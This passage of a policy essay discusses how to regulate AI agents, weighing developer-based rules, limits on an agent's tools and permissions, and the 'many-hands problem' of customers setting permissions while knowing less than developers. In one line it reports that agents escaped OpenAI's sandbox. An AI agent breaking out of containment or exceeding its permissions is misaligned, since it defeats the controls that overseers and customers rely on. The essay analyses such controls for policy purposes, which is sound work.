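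The developer-based column depends most on how each law is written. A law that applies to a company could in principle require it to add up the harm from all its products, and no other kind of rule covers so much of what one company does. California's definition of harm does not require companies to do this. Whichever kind of rule lawmakers choose, they therefore still need to define harm in a way that includes totals.

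### Limits on what an agent can reach

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that any rule built around a model or system in isolation can deal with agents. They want regulators to consider an agent's tools, permissions and setting, and to draw on areas of law that already shape them, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends restricting where people deploy an AI system and which tools and permissions it has. Companies can apply these limits now, while researchers still argue about capability thresholds.

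Restricting an agent's access makes better use of the deployment than the EU's high-risk test does, because it changes what the agent can do. An office agent that can open only one folder of invoices and has no route to outside networks will find it very hard to break into a supplier's server, regardless of what its seller wrote in the manual.

Restrictions can make an agent less useful, and they can fail. An agent cannot book travel without access to the web, but every exception to a restriction gives it more room to cause harm. Agents also found a way out of OpenAI's sandbox. Limits on tools do very little about a chatbot that harms people only by talking to them.

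Often a customer sets the permissions, despite knowing much less about the model than its developer does. Gardhouse and colleagues call this division of knowledge and control the "many-hands problem". They argue that companies further down the supply chain need technical means to monitor or override an agent, not just a document from the provider. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the AI Act already requires. That would help officials see problems that span several companies, but would still leave out many of the companies that make agents' tools.
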